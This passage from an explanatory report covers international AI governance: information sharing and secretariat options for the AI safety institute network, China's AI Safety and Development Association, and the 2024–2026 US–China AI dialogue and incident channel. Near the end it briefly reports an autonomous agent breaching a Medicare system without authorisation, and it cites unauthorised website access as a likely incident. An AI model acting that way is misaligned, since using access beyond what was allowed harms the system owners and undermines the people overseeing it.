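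They also sorted information by risk. A body loses little by explaining how its government set it up, what it counts as an AI incident, or which software it uses for tests. It has more reason to withhold the design of a company's model or a new technique for drawing out hidden abilities, because a rival could use either to build a stronger system. Test results are a difficult middle case. Sharing them would inform members that have no access to models, but it might discourage companies from taking part in voluntary tests, and some results involve national security.

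For the most sensitive work, they suggested sharing methods only among members with existing intelligence ties and suitable security. Four of the network's ten members (Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States) belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. Limiting access to these four would be practical, but it would exclude France, Japan and South Korea, which have frontier ambitions or important AI industries. Those countries might reasonably ask why they should share their best work with a network that keeps its most useful findings from them. More flexibly, the network could decide access by subject, so that Japan, for example, could see the material on financial fraud without joining an intelligence alliance.

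*Safer together*, a 2024 article connected with the non-profit The Future Society, compared three kinds of secretariat. The secretariat could rotate among the members, as in the G7, which spreads influence but loses experience at each change. An international organisation such as the OECD could run it, which would reassure smaller countries but might slow the work. Or one country could host it permanently, which offers continuity but lets the host's priorities dominate. Britain's role as coordinator is closest to the last of these. Nobody has published evidence that Britain abuses that role, and the Seoul essays came from three other members.

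The same article proposed mutual recognition, under which members would accept each other's evaluations so that developers don't have to repeat similar tests in many countries. This would be difficult because, as the 2024 tests showed, careful teams can get different scores from the same model. Recognition also matters most where a test has legal consequences, and the EU has the clearest reason of any member to insist on its own judgement. Members could start smaller by recognising each other's records of how a test was run, so that a second team repeats only the doubtful parts.

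The article also warned that institutes which specialise too much become dependent on each other, so that a diplomatic quarrel can stop their cooperation. That risk was hypothetical in 2024, but after the restrictions of 2026, a British official planning to leave some field of testing to the Americans would have to take it seriously.

### China's association

China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which introduced itself in Paris in February 2025, around the time of the international AI summit there. It brings together existing organisations and is not the same kind of government testing body as the institutes. The organisations include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology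 (CAICT).

Several of these institutions test models or do research on AI safety. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (2025), Singer, Elmgren and Guest concluded that the association's main function was to represent China in international discussions. It did not appear to have a large testing programme of its own. Its best-known figures include Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister.

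Other parts of the Chinese state hold the power over AI companies. The Cyberspace Administration of China requires many public chatbots to pass a security assessment and register before they launch, which is more than the American government can legally demand under its voluntary framework. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology makes industrial policy, and CAICT is one of its research institutes. The association can therefore pass a foreign warning to people who know the right officials, but it cannot give companies orders or promise that a ministry will do so.

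That makes the association a useful research partner, but it is uncertain how useful it would be in an emergency. Adan and colleagues suggested that the network could admit particular Chinese researchers, university centres or technical organisations as associates or observers, since the United States and its allies might not accept the Chinese government. Several of the association's members would fit that description.

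The main objection to including Chinese testers is that methods for testing dangerous abilities can also help somebody to build them, and it is hard to be sure that a Chinese laboratory would keep them from the state. There is also a legal obstacle, because in March 2025 the US Commerce Department put the Beijing Academy on its Entity List, which restricts exports to named organisations. The US centre belongs to the same department and would have to be careful about what technology it shared. It could still discuss published methods, which are most of what the network exchanges. If the network keeps Chinese testers out, the United States and China, which build most of the leading models, may not share common testing methods.

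### The US–China dialogue

American and Chinese officials met in Switzerland in 2024 to discuss AI, after Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed on talks in 2023. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), people who attended said that the Chinese delegation treated runaway AI as an academic worry and soon turned to American export controls. Jake Sullivan, who was Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Beijing saw American proposals for limits as "a trap". In November 2024 Biden and Xi did agree that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

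The Trump administration showed little interest until Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, but by May it was discussing an emergency channel with Beijing. In September, during a round of trade talks, the two sides held what China's commerce ministry called their first dialogue on AI (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). Days later, during Xi's visit to Washington, both governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for AI incidents.

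Accounts of the timing differ slightly. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the next round would be in November, while *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) cited the White House as saying the dialogue would meet by November.

The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng lead the dialogue. They also lead the trade talks, so they know each other and have real authority. But Bessent's department helped write new restrictions on Chinese access to AI chips in November, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. If He Lifeng wants to talk about chips when Bessent wants to talk about accidents, the dialogue could turn out as the Swiss meeting did.

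Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). CAISSI does this testing on the American side, and CAICT or the Shanghai AI Laboratory could discuss it for China. No public account describes a formal role for any of them. CAISSI's position is also delicate because its tasks include assessing Chinese models.

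The officials who will answer the incident channel are also unknown. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, thought the value of the deal depended on who staffs each end and whether the text defines an "incident". Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the channel would probably need dedicated technical staff, who could work through existing safety institutions or new regulators. He suggested that one likely reason to use it would be an autonomous agent accessing a website without authorisation.

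The Medicare breach shows the problem such staff would face. If the agent had entered a Chinese health ministry's portal instead, Beijing might have noticed an attack from American servers and had to decide whether a government was behind it. If Beijing had called Washington, officials there would have known nothing about the attack, because OpenAI itself had not yet noticed the breach. Triolo therefore thinks that each country first needs to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The American government has so far only warned companies not to delay.

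People close to the Chinese side seem to have considered the same gap. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, predicted that the November talks would cover how to classify risks, which incidents to report and how quickly, and what should happen if one side fails to report them. It also called for more countries to have a voice. That could one day give the network a role, since its members have already compared their methods for testing agents.

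Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that the two had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement, which goes further than the nuclear understanding of 2024 (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). China's Xinhua gave a more general account, reporting that Xi had called for both countries to keep AI under human control, as relayed by Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that Trump also announced "joint guardrails" but gave no details of their content or timing.

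It is less clear whether the separate exchange between Bessent's and He's teams took place. The Taiwanese news site UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that preparations were under way for 27 November, but this is a single source. On 24 November, five days after the leaders met in Shenzhen, a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* still listed the next dialogue for that month, which suggests that the leaders' meeting did not count as the exchange. Neither government is known to have announced a result from 27 November or named the people who will run the incident channel. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.
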